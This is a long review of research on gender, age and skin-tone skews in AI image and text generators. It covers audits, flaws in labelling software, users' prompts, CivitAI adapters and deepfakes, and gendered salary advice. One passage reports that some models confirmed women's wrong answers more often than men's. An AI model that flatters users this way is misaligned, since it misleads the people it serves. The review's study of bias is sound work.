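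Sixty people rated 1,200 of the pictures, three people to each. They lived in the UK, were aged 20 to 35 and used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, and the researchers had recruited only women and non-binary people. The main results were:

- 86.5% of ratings put the person's skin among the three lightest of six types on a scale that dermatologists use.
- 74% put the person's age between 18 and 34.
- 22% fell in the upper half of a six-point scale from "safe for work" to "not safe for work".

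The paper's abstract describes the last figure as 22% of images with "explicit content". This wording is too strong, since a rating of four out of six might mean a tight dress. Some images did contain nudity, even though F-Lite's developers say they trained it only on safe images.

The raters agreed fairly well about skin tone (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) and age (0.67), but much less about whether a picture seemed to have a beauty filter (0.30) or looked exaggeratedly ugly (0.31). The study's results on youth are therefore firmer than its results on beauty.

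Dinkar and colleagues also report that negative adjectives led to more sexualised pictures and that non-binary people looked younger than women. These comparisons need checking because the software package they name normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's, and they seem to have read the differences the other way round. They were surprised to find that women with positive descriptions looked uglier than women with neutral ones, but if the package subtracted in its usual order, those women looked less ugly. The percentages in the list above don't depend on the order of subtraction.

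The researchers had expected generators to leave out unattractive features even when prompted for them, but the evidence was mixed. Overall, ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt didn't differ significantly between positive and negative adjectives. However, prompts for "a woman with narrow lips" produced women with full lips, and some of the men "with deep wrinkles" had no visible wrinkles.

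### An ideal or an average

The study does not compare its pictures with a real population, so some of its numbers are hard to judge. The 86.5% figure for lighter skin might roughly match the population of Britain but be far off for the world as a whole. The age figure is easier to assess, because no rich country has three-quarters of its adults under 35.

These pictures don't show an average adult, but that doesn't prove they show an ideal. Flawless skin is poor evidence either way. When psychologists blend photographs of many faces, the result tends to look smoother and more attractive than most of the originals, because individual blemishes cancel out. A generator that tended towards the typical face could therefore produce good skin without having learned that people admire it. Youth is better evidence of an ideal, because blending adults of all ages would produce a face that looks to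 be in its forties.

The type of adjective in the prompt had no significant overall effect on how old people looked, so the prompts explain little of their youth, even though a third used flattering adjectives that might suggest someone young. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 594 stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 on everyday subjects such as online banking, rising prices and making friends. When the prompt asked only for a story about "a person", the models also mostly wrote about younger adults. Middle-aged people were largely absent, although they would have been central if the models had averaged across ages. The study didn't separate the results by gender, so it doesn't show whether the preference for youth is stronger for women.

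The youthfulness of generated people could come from the choice of pictures rather than from an ideal that people would defend. In the IMDb and celebrity collections, the most common age for women was in the twenties. A generator could reproduce the average of such photographs exactly and still show people much younger than the public. Any ideal or desire would then have had its effect earlier, when editors, casting directors and photographers decided whom to show. Dinkar and colleagues didn't measure the ages of people in their generators' training pictures, so they can't tell whether the models added to the youthfulness.

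Users can introduce a beauty ideal through a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture, which some image generators accept. The software uses this list in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so each step moves the picture away from the listed words. Dinkar and colleagues found that the instructions for one popular model recommend listing "ugly" alongside "bad anatomy" and "malformed limbs". They didn't use negative prompts in their own tests, so such prompts didn't cause the youth and smooth skin in their results. Users can also introduce an ideal by asking for beautiful women directly.

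Any ideal of youthful beauty in these images differs between women and men. In Leppälampi and colleagues' pictures, just over a fifth of the men generated by Ideogram and DALL·E 3 had grey hair or grey beards, but DALL·E 3 generated no grey-haired women. It often gave the men with grey hair or beards firm jaws and unlined skin, so they looked senior but not old.

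## Audits of what generators produce

Companies keep the training data of most commercial generators private, so outsiders study those generators mainly through audits. An audit can cover many more models and situations than a study that traces associations back to training data, but its results depend heavily on the wording of the prompts and the software that labels the output.

### From jobs to everyday life

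The best-known early audits date from 2023 and used the names of jobs as prompts. Gupta and Brown (2026), who review them in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, write that Bianchi and colleagues found pictures from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion closer to old stereotypes than to the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues found that white men dominated the pictures of about 150 occupations. Bloomberg counted judges. Women were about 3% of those that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew but 34% of judges in the United States, a comparison that Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*

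These generators are now several generations old. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), whose lead authors also labelled the people in LAION-400M, looked beyond jobs to everyday situations in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They compiled 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, objects, places and jobs, and made 200 pictures from each prompt with each of five image generators. They discarded pictures that showed nobody or people of different genders, which left nearly 2.3 million, about 71% of the total.

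The generators mostly drew women in scenes of caring for or dealing with people, and men in scenes of technical work and physical labour. Household roles followed the traditional division, and women rarely appeared in scenes about money.

Girrbach and colleagues could check only the pictures for job prompts against workforce statistics. For most of the other prompts, it is hard to tell whether the pictures reflect facts or beliefs. Women do more of the cooking and childcare in most countries, so a generator that draws mostly women in kitchens could have learned a fact, a stereotype or both. Nobody keeps official figures on who stands next to a bicycle or sits in a café, so for objects and places the only available standard is an even split.

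### Software that miscounts women

Labelling 2.3 million pictures by hand is impractical, so large audits rely on software to record perceived gender. Lyu and colleagues tested seven of the tools researchers use. They had three image generators (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0) each make 20 pictures for each of 100 descriptions, such as "a lawyer" or "loyal". Two people labelled all 6,000 pictures. They couldn't assign a gender to 12.48% of them, because the picture showed several people, nobody or somebody's back. Of the remaining pictures, 72% showed men.

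To compare the tools with the human labels, Lyu and colleagues calculated a bias score for each generator. If a prompt yields *m* pictures of men and *f* of women, its score is

|*m* − *f*| / (*m* + *f*)

and the generator's score is the average over all the prompts. A score of 0 means that every prompt gave an even split, and 1 means that every prompt gave only one gender. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.752, equivalent to a split of about 88 to 12 on a typical prompt. The score has a drawback with small samples. A generator that chose each person's gender by tossing a coin would rarely produce exactly ten men and ten women, and would score about 0.18 on average with 20 pictures per prompt.

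None of the seven tools reproduced the human scores exactly. The worst, CLIP-Prob, gave Dreamlike Photoreal a score of 0.801, compared with 0.631 from the human labels. This is the paper's headline overestimate of 26.95%. CLIP-Prob labels a picture only when its confidence is high, and it discarded 81% of the pictures that people had found easy to label. It also ranked two of the generators in the wrong order. MiVOLO came within 3% of the human score for every generator, but partly because its errors cancelled out. Three other tools were more accurate on individual prompts.

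All seven tools recognised men more reliably than women. FairFace, one of the best, correctly labelled 99% of men and 88% of women, while Face++ correctly labelled 98% of men and 77% of women. If a generator drew equal numbers of women and men, Face++ would label about 39% of them as women. Such errors could account for many of the smaller gaps that audits report, but they can't turn an even split into 3% women.

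Even an accurate count may not reflect what viewers mean by bias. In *BAFIS* (2026), Klassert, Ulges and Fu collected people's ratings of pictures from five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and FLUX.1-dev. Standard measures of bias correlated only partly with these ratings.

### Whether newer generators are less skewed

The widest comparison of old and new models provides little evidence about gender bias. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They prompted each model for pictures of 100 random objects, then measured how often the pictures included things the prompt didn't mention or omitted things it did mention. A model that added a tree to every picture of an apple would count as biased. General-purpose models improved over the period, while models for anime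 and other art styles got worse. However, a model could improve on this measure without any change in how it depicts men and women.

Gupta and Brown measured gender in four versions of Stable Diffusion. They used 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, with five wordings of the prompt and 20 pictures for each wording. The table gives their main results.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Men in all pictures | Average distance from an even split, job by job | Women compared with the US workforce |
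|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points too few |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points too few |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points too few |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points too few |

Whether the newest version is fairer than the oldest depends on the standard of comparison. Version 3 Medium is no closer than version 1.5 to an even split in each job, but it is about seven points closer to the workforce. Distance from an even split is also a poor measure of stereotyping here, because the real workforce in these 20 jobs is on average 31 points from an even split, according to the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown list. A generator that copied the workforce perfectly would therefore look more stereotyped by that measure than both versions.

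The older versions were unrealistic because they drew men in nearly every job, including jobs that women mostly do. In version XL's images, 31% of hair stylists were women, compared with 92% of hair stylists in the United States. Across all four versions, men were 57.6% of the people in historically female jobs. That figure fell to 45.2% in version 3 Medium, while men remained about 95% of the people in historically male jobs. This sharper division of jobs between women and men brought the newest version closer to the actual workforce.

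The exact percentages are doubtful. Men were 35% to 42% of the nurses in Gupta and Brown's pictures, which doesn't fit Girrbach and colleagues' results or the stereotype, and nobody has explained why. The labelling software may be partly responsible. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which Lyu and colleagues didn't test, and set it to give a label even when it found no face. One author checked 50 pictures and disagreed with two labels, but only about a dozen of those pictures would have shown women, so the check could have missed a sizeable error rate for women.

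Gupta and Brown also made all their Stable Diffusion pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, whereas version XL normally works at 1,024 by 1,024. This could have made version XL look worse than it is. Still, Lyu and colleagues, using human labels, also found a slightly higher bias score for version XL than for version 3.

### Opposite defaults

Differences between companies can be much larger than those between versions. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Balestrio tested two commercial generators in January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts asked for a photorealistic picture of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone", without mentioning a job or an activity. Each generator made 400 pictures from each prompt.

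| Prompt | Women in Gemini's pictures | Women in GPT Image's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Balestrio also used DeepFace, but a tool that often mistook women for men couldn't produce opposite results for the two generators.

These results fit the mirror argument poorly. Half of all people are women, so neither generator reflects the facts. Nor can both reflect the same society's beliefs about what a typical person looks like. Google and OpenAI may have trained on different pictures, but two large collections of web images probably wouldn't differ this much in how often they show women. The difference seems more likely to come from how the companies built or adjusted the models. Balestrio treats both models as black boxes and doesn't claim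 to know the cause.

In GPT Image, the share of women ranged from under 1% to over 72% across the four prompts, even though they mean nearly the same thing. One possible explanation is that people may use "someone" and "a human being" to caption different kinds of photographs, much as they write "president" under pictures of many people who aren't heads of state.

The two generators shared some defaults. The software classified more than 95% of the people in each set of pictures as white, and their estimated ages averaged 26.5 in Gemini's pictures and 31.7 in GPT Image's. Balestrio also noticed that the women often wore visible make-up, such as blush.

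Counting women and men also doesn't show what the people in the pictures are doing. *Strike a POSE* (2026) compares pictures of a man and a woman in the same job from four image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. In its examples, the man is working, while the woman poses or smiles at the camera. This happens even when she is a receptionist or a veterinarian, jobs in which women are common. The examples were chosen to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. The pattern might come from the training photographs. Photographers often ask people to smile at the camera, and if they ask women more often, a generator could learn to show women smiling even if no caption mentions it.

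### Searching for the most skewed prompts

Researchers usually write an audit's prompts themselves, so they find only the skews they think to look for. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a program look for skewed prompts instead. A language model writes a prompt a piece at a time, under instructions not to reveal gender. At each step, the program has an image generator start on several pictures for each candidate wording, and estimates from the network's internal activity how likely each picture is to show a man. It keeps the wordings with the highest scores, where

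score = log(probability of the wording) + *λ* × log(average probability of a man)

The first term favours prompts that read like normal English, and the second favours prompts that produce men. A larger *λ* gives the second term more weight. The same method can search for prompts that produce women.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, occupation prompts written by people produced 53% men, while prompts the language model wrote without guidance produced 69%. Two audits of the same generator could therefore differ by 16 points just because their prompts came from different sources. When Plitsis and colleagues told the language model to aim for men, the figure rose to 85%, and adding the search raised it to 91%. Prompts designed to bring out women without naming them produced only 46% women from the instruction alone and 66% with the search.

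Small additions to a prompt could greatly change the gender balance of the images. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. A doctor with "compassionate eyes", a "warm smile" and gently folded hands was a woman in 85% of pictures. Words about technology, music and thinking tended to produce men, while words about crafts, books, gardens and emotions tended to produce women.

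These associations are better evidence that generators reflect beliefs than a count of engineers by gender is. Most engineers are men, but no labour statistic suggests that nearly all scientists who concentrate are men. The associations match the familiar stereotype that men think and women care. They could also arise if photographers prefer to show male scientists frowning at equipment and female ones smiling, which is roughly the pattern in *Strike a POSE*.

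The search is designed to find extreme cases, as was Bolukbasi and colleagues' search for gendered word pairs. A result of 91% men applies to the prompts the program selected, not to those people normally write.

### Bears, birds and pronouns

Most audits of text also concern people, including audits of reference letters, stories about workers, and résumés, in which ChatGPT made women younger than men. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) studied stories about talking animals. They gave six language models story openings such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The models finished each story in up to three sentences, and the researchers recorded whether they called the animal "he", "she", "it" or "they", or used no pronoun. The prompts covered seven animals and four settings and produced 23,800 stories. Software identified which pronouns referred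 to the animal, and its results agreed closely with hand labels on a sample of 200 stories.

The study is unusually useful for testing the mirror argument because similar data exist for books and for people. For the earlier *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, and journalists at The Pudding, a data-journalism site, recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books. They also asked more than 1,300 people to finish nearly the same story. Researchers can therefore compare a model's stories with both popular children's books and what people write when asked.

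Stories about animals also avoid the usual difficulty of separating facts from beliefs. When a model makes an engineer male, it could be following employment figures. About half of real bears are female, so a skew towards male bears in a story can only come from convention or from something in the model. Finkley and colleagues also guessed that developers had paid less attention to animals than to doctors and flight attendants, in which case the stories would show more of what the models had learned from their training text.

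The table gives the results. The last column leaves out the neutral and ungendered characters and shows what share of the others were male.

| Source | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 68% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
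| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |

The models favored male animals, as people do, but much more strongly. Male animals appeared in 9,673 stories and female animals in 513. Of the 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear.

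Some of the gap between the models and people arises because the people wrote only about the river. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female, so males made up 92% of the gendered animals, compared with 95% across all settings. The human sample was also unusual. Walsh and the journalists recruited readers of The Pudding by email and social media, more of them women than men, and told them that the study was about people's "predictive tendencies". A different group might have written more male animals, but the books, which are a separate check, have an even lower male share than the people's stories.

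The randomness setting, called temperature, doesn't explain the gap either. A low temperature makes a model's most likely words even more likely. But if a model had learned to write "he" three times as often as "she", as people did, raising the male share from 75% to 95% would take a temperature of about 0.37. Finkley and colleagues used temperatures between 0.5 and 1.25 and saw little difference in the pronouns.

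### Did "it" replace "she"?

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral language is part of the problem. On average, the models made roughly 40% of animals male, about the same share as people did. Their share of female animals was 11 percentage points lower than people's and their share of neutral animals about 10 points higher, so "it" seems to have replaced "she". Differences between animals seem to support this. In the books, birds, ducks and cats were the only common animals that were more often female than male. In the river stories, the models left 99% of birds and 89% of cats without a gender, while people did so for 64% and 53%. Dogs, which are usually male in the books, were the only animal that the models left ungendered less often than people did.

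The differences between models suggest that neutral language does not drive out female characters. OLMo 3 used neutral language most, in 85% of stories, yet it had the second-highest share of female characters and the male share closest to people's. GPT-5.1 used it less than people did, yet only 1.8% of its animals were female, and male characters made up the difference. Six models are too few to settle the question, but a model that stopped calling animals "it" would probably make many more of them male.

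In *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026), Melanie Walsh said that the models are amplifying human biases and also "twisting them in strange, unexpected ways". Walsh suspects that companies use neutrality to avoid bias, but confirming what developers chose would require other evidence.

GPT-4o also assigns gender very differently to animals than to human characters. Chen and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o for stories about workers, and most of the stories had women as main characters. When GPT-4o gave an animal a gender, it was male 93% of the time. So the model does not consistently favor male or female characters. Children's books also treat people and animals differently. Finkley and colleagues cite research by McCabe and others showing that female human characters became more common during the twentieth century while female animals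 did not. That would explain a somewhat higher share of males among a model's animals than among its human characters, but not 93%, which is well above the share of male animals in the books.

### Prompts in other languages

The animal stories were all in English, where a writer can call a frog "he", "she" or "it". The Spanish word for frog, *la rana*, is feminine, and The Pudding mentions a study suggesting that this may lead Spanish speakers to imagine frogs as female. If a model wrote more female frogs in Spanish, it could be following Spanish-speaking culture or just Spanish grammar.

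Image generators have the same problem. Researchers in Germany tested them with MAGBIG, a set of equivalent prompts about people in several languages. Some of these languages, such as German, use a masculine job title for a person of unspecified gender, while others, such as Korean and Chinese, have no grammatical gender. TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* reports that the masculine titles produced the strongest bias. With these titles, "accountant" produced mostly white men, though caring jobs still tended to produce women. Explicitly feminine titles produced almost only women. Neutral wordings, including the German forms with an asterisk meant to include everyone, reduced the stereotypes only slightly, and the pictures matched the prompts less well.

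Rinner (2025) quotes Alexander Fraser, one of the researchers, as saying that language structures have "a considerable influence" on the generators' bias. For example, a German who captions a photograph of a female accountant will usually write *Buchhalterin*, the feminine form. Photographs captioned *Buchhalter* will therefore show mostly men, even if half of German accountants are women. A generator that learned from such captions would draw men for *Buchhalter*, much as Stable Diffusion drew men for "mechanic", except that here grammar makes captioners mention a woman's gender.

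So a more male result in German doesn't show that German culture is more sexist than English-speaking culture, or that the generator has learned anything about Germany. To test whether a generator has learned about local culture, researchers would need jobs whose gender balance differs between countries. Suppose most pharmacists are women in one country and men in another. A generator that followed local culture would draw mostly women when prompted in the first country's language and mostly men when prompted in the second's. One that relied on English-language pictures would draw much the same people for both, apart from the effects of grammar. Languages without grammatical gender would make the cleanest test. Researchers could also avoid the effects of grammar by comparing two countries that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico, and naming the country in the prompt.

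### From skewed output to causes and users

Melanie Walsh told UW News that researchers can only "poke at them from the outside" because companies own most of these models. An audit can rule out some causes by changing one thing at a time, as the temperature test did, but it can't show whether a skew began in the training data or in something the developer did later. GPT-4o made 40% of its animals male, and GPT-5.1 made 65% male. Finkley and colleagues think post-training probably contributed to such differences, but they can't rule out a change in the training text. Of their six models, only OLMo 3 has public training data, so researchers could count how often "he" and "she" refer to bears in that text and compare the result with the model's 78%.

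Audits also provide little evidence of how often people encounter these skews. Gupta and Brown's averages give pilots the same weight as teachers, although users may ask for far more pictures of one than of the other. The researchers also point out that many Stable Diffusion users add negative prompts or change the guidance scale, either of which can alter who appears. Someone who types "a female engineer" doesn't see the generator's default for "an engineer". A 60% skew in a common prompt could affect millions of pictures, more than a 95% skew in a prompt that people rarely use.

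## What users ask for

Researchers write the prompts for an audit, so audits can't show what people want from a generator. Logs of real requests can, which makes them the most direct test of whether generative AI reflects people's desires as well as facts and beliefs. But when someone types "a beautiful woman in a bikini" and gets one, the stereotype in the picture came from the user rather than the model.

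### The first users of Stable Diffusion

Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, analysed 1.8 million prompts that 10,380 people wrote for Stable Diffusion on the chat platform Discord, soon after the generator came out in 2022. They picked out prompts that contained "woman", "girl", "female" or "gal", or the male equivalents, and dropped any that mixed the two. Of the remaining prompts, 67.8% described women and 32.2% described men. The 1.8 million figure covers the whole log, though the abstract gives the impression that all of those prompts were about men or women. The gendered prompts produced about 2.4 million of the log's 14 million pictures.

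The two-to-one ratio is not a direct measure of users' preference for pictures of women, because a keyword search finds only prompts that state a gender. Stable Diffusion usually drew a man for "a mechanic", so users had to specify gender only if they wanted a woman. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar habit among caption writers, who mentioned a mechanic's gender 68% of the time for women and 30% for men. If users wanted equal numbers of women and men and mentioned gender at those rates, women would make up 68 / (68 + 30) ≈ 69% of the gendered prompts, very close to the actual 67.8%. Most subjects are less lopsided than mechanics, so this habit probably explains only part of the imbalance.

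The vocabulary of the prompts is better evidence. Asadchy and Schich took equal numbers of prompts about women and men and fitted a formula that guesses the gender from the other words:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the prompt describes a woman. Each *x* is the weight of one word in the prompt, which is higher for words that are rare in other prompts. Each *b* measures how strongly that word predicts a woman (if positive) or a man (if negative). The formula classified roughly three-quarters of the prompts correctly, though the preprint still contains a reminder to update the accuracy figures. The table lists some of the most predictive words.

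| Theme | Prompts for women | Prompts for men |
|---|---|---|
| Looks | beautiful, sexy, pretty, gorgeous, bikini, lips | handsome, beard, jaw, bald, old |
| Power | goddess, giantess | god, iron, lion, masculine |
| Roles | engineer, witch, princess | none |
| Celebrities | Gal Gadot | Steve McQueen |

Some of these words are weak evidence about culture. "Beard" and "bald" predict men because most people with beards or bald heads are men. Gal Gadot may appear partly because "gal" was one of the search terms. "Engineer" probably predicts women because people who wanted a male engineer didn't need to mention his gender. But no fact about women's bodies explains why "beautiful" and "sexy" predict women, and these words plausibly express what users wanted to see. "Old" predicts men, so users themselves asked for some of the age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found in online pictures. Asadchy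 and Schich also link the descriptions of women to submission, but none of the words they list describes it.

Users wrote longer descriptions of women than of men across the whole range of prompt lengths. The median prompt had 23 words. A longer prompt leaves less for the generator to fill in, so users may have determined more of what appeared in pictures of women than in pictures of men.

Asadchy and Schich warn against generalising from these users, who were early adopters and probably young and tech-savvy. The log also doesn't record users' gender, so it can't show whether men wrote most of the prompts for beautiful women.

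### Generators that users build

Some users don't just prompt image generators but modify them. Many share the results on CivitAI, a website for image models and the pictures people make with them. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on more than 40 million of the site's pictures and 231,252 of its models for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026. About 96% of the models were adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained on chosen pictures, that users add to an existing generator to make it draw a particular style, object or person. The generator's original weights stay the same.

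Adapters show what people want more clearly than a company's generator does, because an adapter's maker decides what it should draw and finds pictures to match.

Wagner and Cetinic used the software MiVOLO to label the people in about 40,000 of the pictures and counted 6.24 women for every man. MiVOLO recognised men more reliably than women when Lyu and colleagues tested it, so the true ratio may be higher. The women looked about 24 on average and the men about 31. The 7.5-year gap is wider than the 6.5 years that Guilbeault and colleagues found among celebrities on the film site IMDb.

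CivitAI rates pictures on five levels. The share rated above the lowest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic call these pictures "not safe for work", but the category includes revealing clothing and violence as well as nudity, so the 80% is not a measure of pornography. The category included 85% of the pictures of women and 74% of the pictures of men. Rating software tends to flag pictures of women more readily, which could account for some of that difference. The site's pictures therefore differ from ordinary photographs mainly in how many show women and how many, of either gender, are rated above the lowest level.

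An adapter can contain things its maker did not choose. Training requires captions, and many makers use software to write them. Wagner and Cetinic could trace the captions of about 11,000 popular models. More than 70% of these matched the vocabulary of a website for anime pictures, which has many sexual terms and few for subjects such as nature. Someone who wanted an adapter for ordinary portraits could therefore unintentionally bring in one online community's way of describing women.

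### Pictures of real people

Some adapters reproduce the face of a real person, usually without that person's consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that CivitAI hosted 34,439 models labelled "celebrity" by their makers, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. The researchers also checked a separate set of 2,083 models of real people by hand, on CivitAI and another site, and found that 96% depicted women. Among the checked models on CivitAI, those of women accounted for 98% of downloads.

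Famous people are nowhere near 96% female, and nobody thinks they are, so the skew must come largely from what makers and downloaders wanted. Hawkins and colleagues note that people made sexual fakes with photo-editing software long before image generators existed.

The models came from relatively few people. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded any, and about half of those had uploaded just one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Downloads are a better guide to demand, but one person can download many models, so 15 million downloads could come from far fewer people.

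Another measure of demand comes from CivitAI, where users can offer small payments to anyone who makes what they describe. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They classified 48% as explicit, including any request with an example picture that showed partial nudity or graphic violence. Of 323 requests for pictures of real people, 289 were for women and 31 for men. The average payment was about $6 for an explicit request and just over $5 for any other.

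The most active fifth of requesters made about half of the requests. They made 49% of the explicit requests, 53% of the non-explicit ones and 56% of those for real people. Explicit requests were spread slightly more evenly than non-explicit ones, which is evidence against blaming them on a few obsessive customers.

CivitAI banned paid requests for real people in August 2024 and extended its stricter rules to the whole site in May 2025. Most of these figures cover the period before the wider ban.

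### What the user wrote and what the model added

The ratio of six women to one man counts both the women users asked for and those the models generated when the prompt specified neither a woman nor a man. Comparing each picture with its prompt could separate the two groups. Suppose that of 1,000 pictures, 500 come from prompts that ask for a woman, 200 from prompts that ask for a man and 300 from prompts that mention neither. If 240 of those 300 pictures show women, there are 740 women in all. Users asked for 500 of them, and the other 240 are 90 more than an even split of the 300 pictures would give.

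Wagner and Cetinic didn't make this comparison, but they tested the models' contribution by giving the ten most popular complete generators on CivitAI only the word "woman" and then only the word "man", with the same settings each time. Most of the women were nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, from which most of the ten derive, showed the same difference, but milder. The researchers show the pictures without counting them, and some of the ten were made for explicit pictures, so the test demonstrates the difference without measuring it.

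The model added nudity when the prompt was only "woman" because earlier users had built that tendency into it. Later users then made the model popular by downloading it. A newcomer who types the same word therefore gets a picture that reflects other people's desires.

Mainstream generators also add things that nobody requested. In *Strike a POSE*, the contrast between working men and posing women appeared in all four generators. The women and men had the same jobs, so a user's choice of gender can't explain it. Men also held job tools such as a hose or a gavel, and wore watches and glasses that the prompts hadn't mentioned. One generator showed the man working more in 18 of 20 occupations, and the pattern rarely reversed even in jobs that women mostly do. The jobs with the largest differences varied between generators, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. If all four had learned the same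 associations for each job, the correlations should have been higher.

A generator can itself determine the gender of the people it depicts. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, identical prompts produced mostly women from one company's system and mostly men from another's, so users' wishes can't account for the difference.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Researchers can isolate what a text model adds by sending it the same question twice and changing only the user's apparent gender. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They took about 1.1 million opening messages from paying ChatGPT users and generated new answers as if the user had a typically female or male name. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two answers fitted a harmful stereotype, without being told which answer had gone to which name. Its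 ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings.

Answers also vary by chance. Suppose that ChatGPT suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, they will get the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one from the other:

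net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

In this example the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0.

The net rate was below 0.1% for each of the six models on a random sample of requests. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories. On story writing, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and stayed below 1% for the others. Before reinforcement learning, a late stage of post-training, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality.

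The average is low partly because many requests leave little room for a gender stereotype. The test also changes only the name, not the message, so if women and men tend to ask about different subjects or write in different styles, it can't detect how ChatGPT responds to those differences. The study covers only English and two genders, and its models are now several generations old.

Gender stereotypes can more easily affect advice about pay. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) asked models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini what salary to request for a job in Denver. In many cases, the models suggested substantially less when the user was a woman. Telling a model that it was male or female, however, made almost no difference to its scores on a knowledge test. When users gave their gender and asked whether their own answers were right, some models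 said yes to women significantly more often than to men, even when the answers were wrong. A stereotype that women know less would have had the opposite effect. The models may have been more reluctant to correct women, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

The pay gap also appears in newer models. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked models 86,000 questions about negotiating a job offer. The first of their two experiments stated the candidate's gender, and the models recommended an average of $2,408 more for men than for equally qualified women. In the second, only names and pronouns indicated gender, and all four models still suggested more for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594.

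The models also gave women and men different advice about what else to negotiate for. In the first experiment, 80% of the recommendations to ask for childcare support went to women, while 89% of those about working with clients went to men. In the second, the models ranked 25 possible terms by importance, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. None of the questions mentioned children or the candidate's preferences.

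Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly each of the 25 terms suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women, with a correlation of 0.71. This fits the idea that the models reflect common beliefs about who earns and who looks after children. It would also fit models that had learned a real difference, since women may on average care more about flexible hours. Born and colleagues reply that even an accurate average is a poor basis for advising someone who has said nothing about their preferences. This is a good objection to the advice, but it doesn't settle whether the models learned a fact or a belief. The study also can't identify the source of the difference, which could be the original training text, post-training or the instructions that a company gives its model.

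The size of such gaps depends on how the user's identity is signalled. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.2, with 14.8 million questions about health, pay and the law. The researchers indicated the user's race and gender through a first name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation, and also used dialect to indicate race. Their main results concern race, though they report similar patterns for gender. Changing the user's race but not the kind of signal barely altered the pattern of answers (a correlation of about 0.98), whereas changing the kind of signal altered it much more (about 0.66). The gap between groups could grow, shrink or reverse depending on the signal.

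In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues similarly found that stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers were about twice as common when the user's name was in its memory as when the name was in a profile the user had written. Born and colleagues found a gap in the same direction whether gender was stated or implied, which makes their result more convincing. But their dollar figures apply to particular prompts and models, and a user who gave more details might get a smaller gap.

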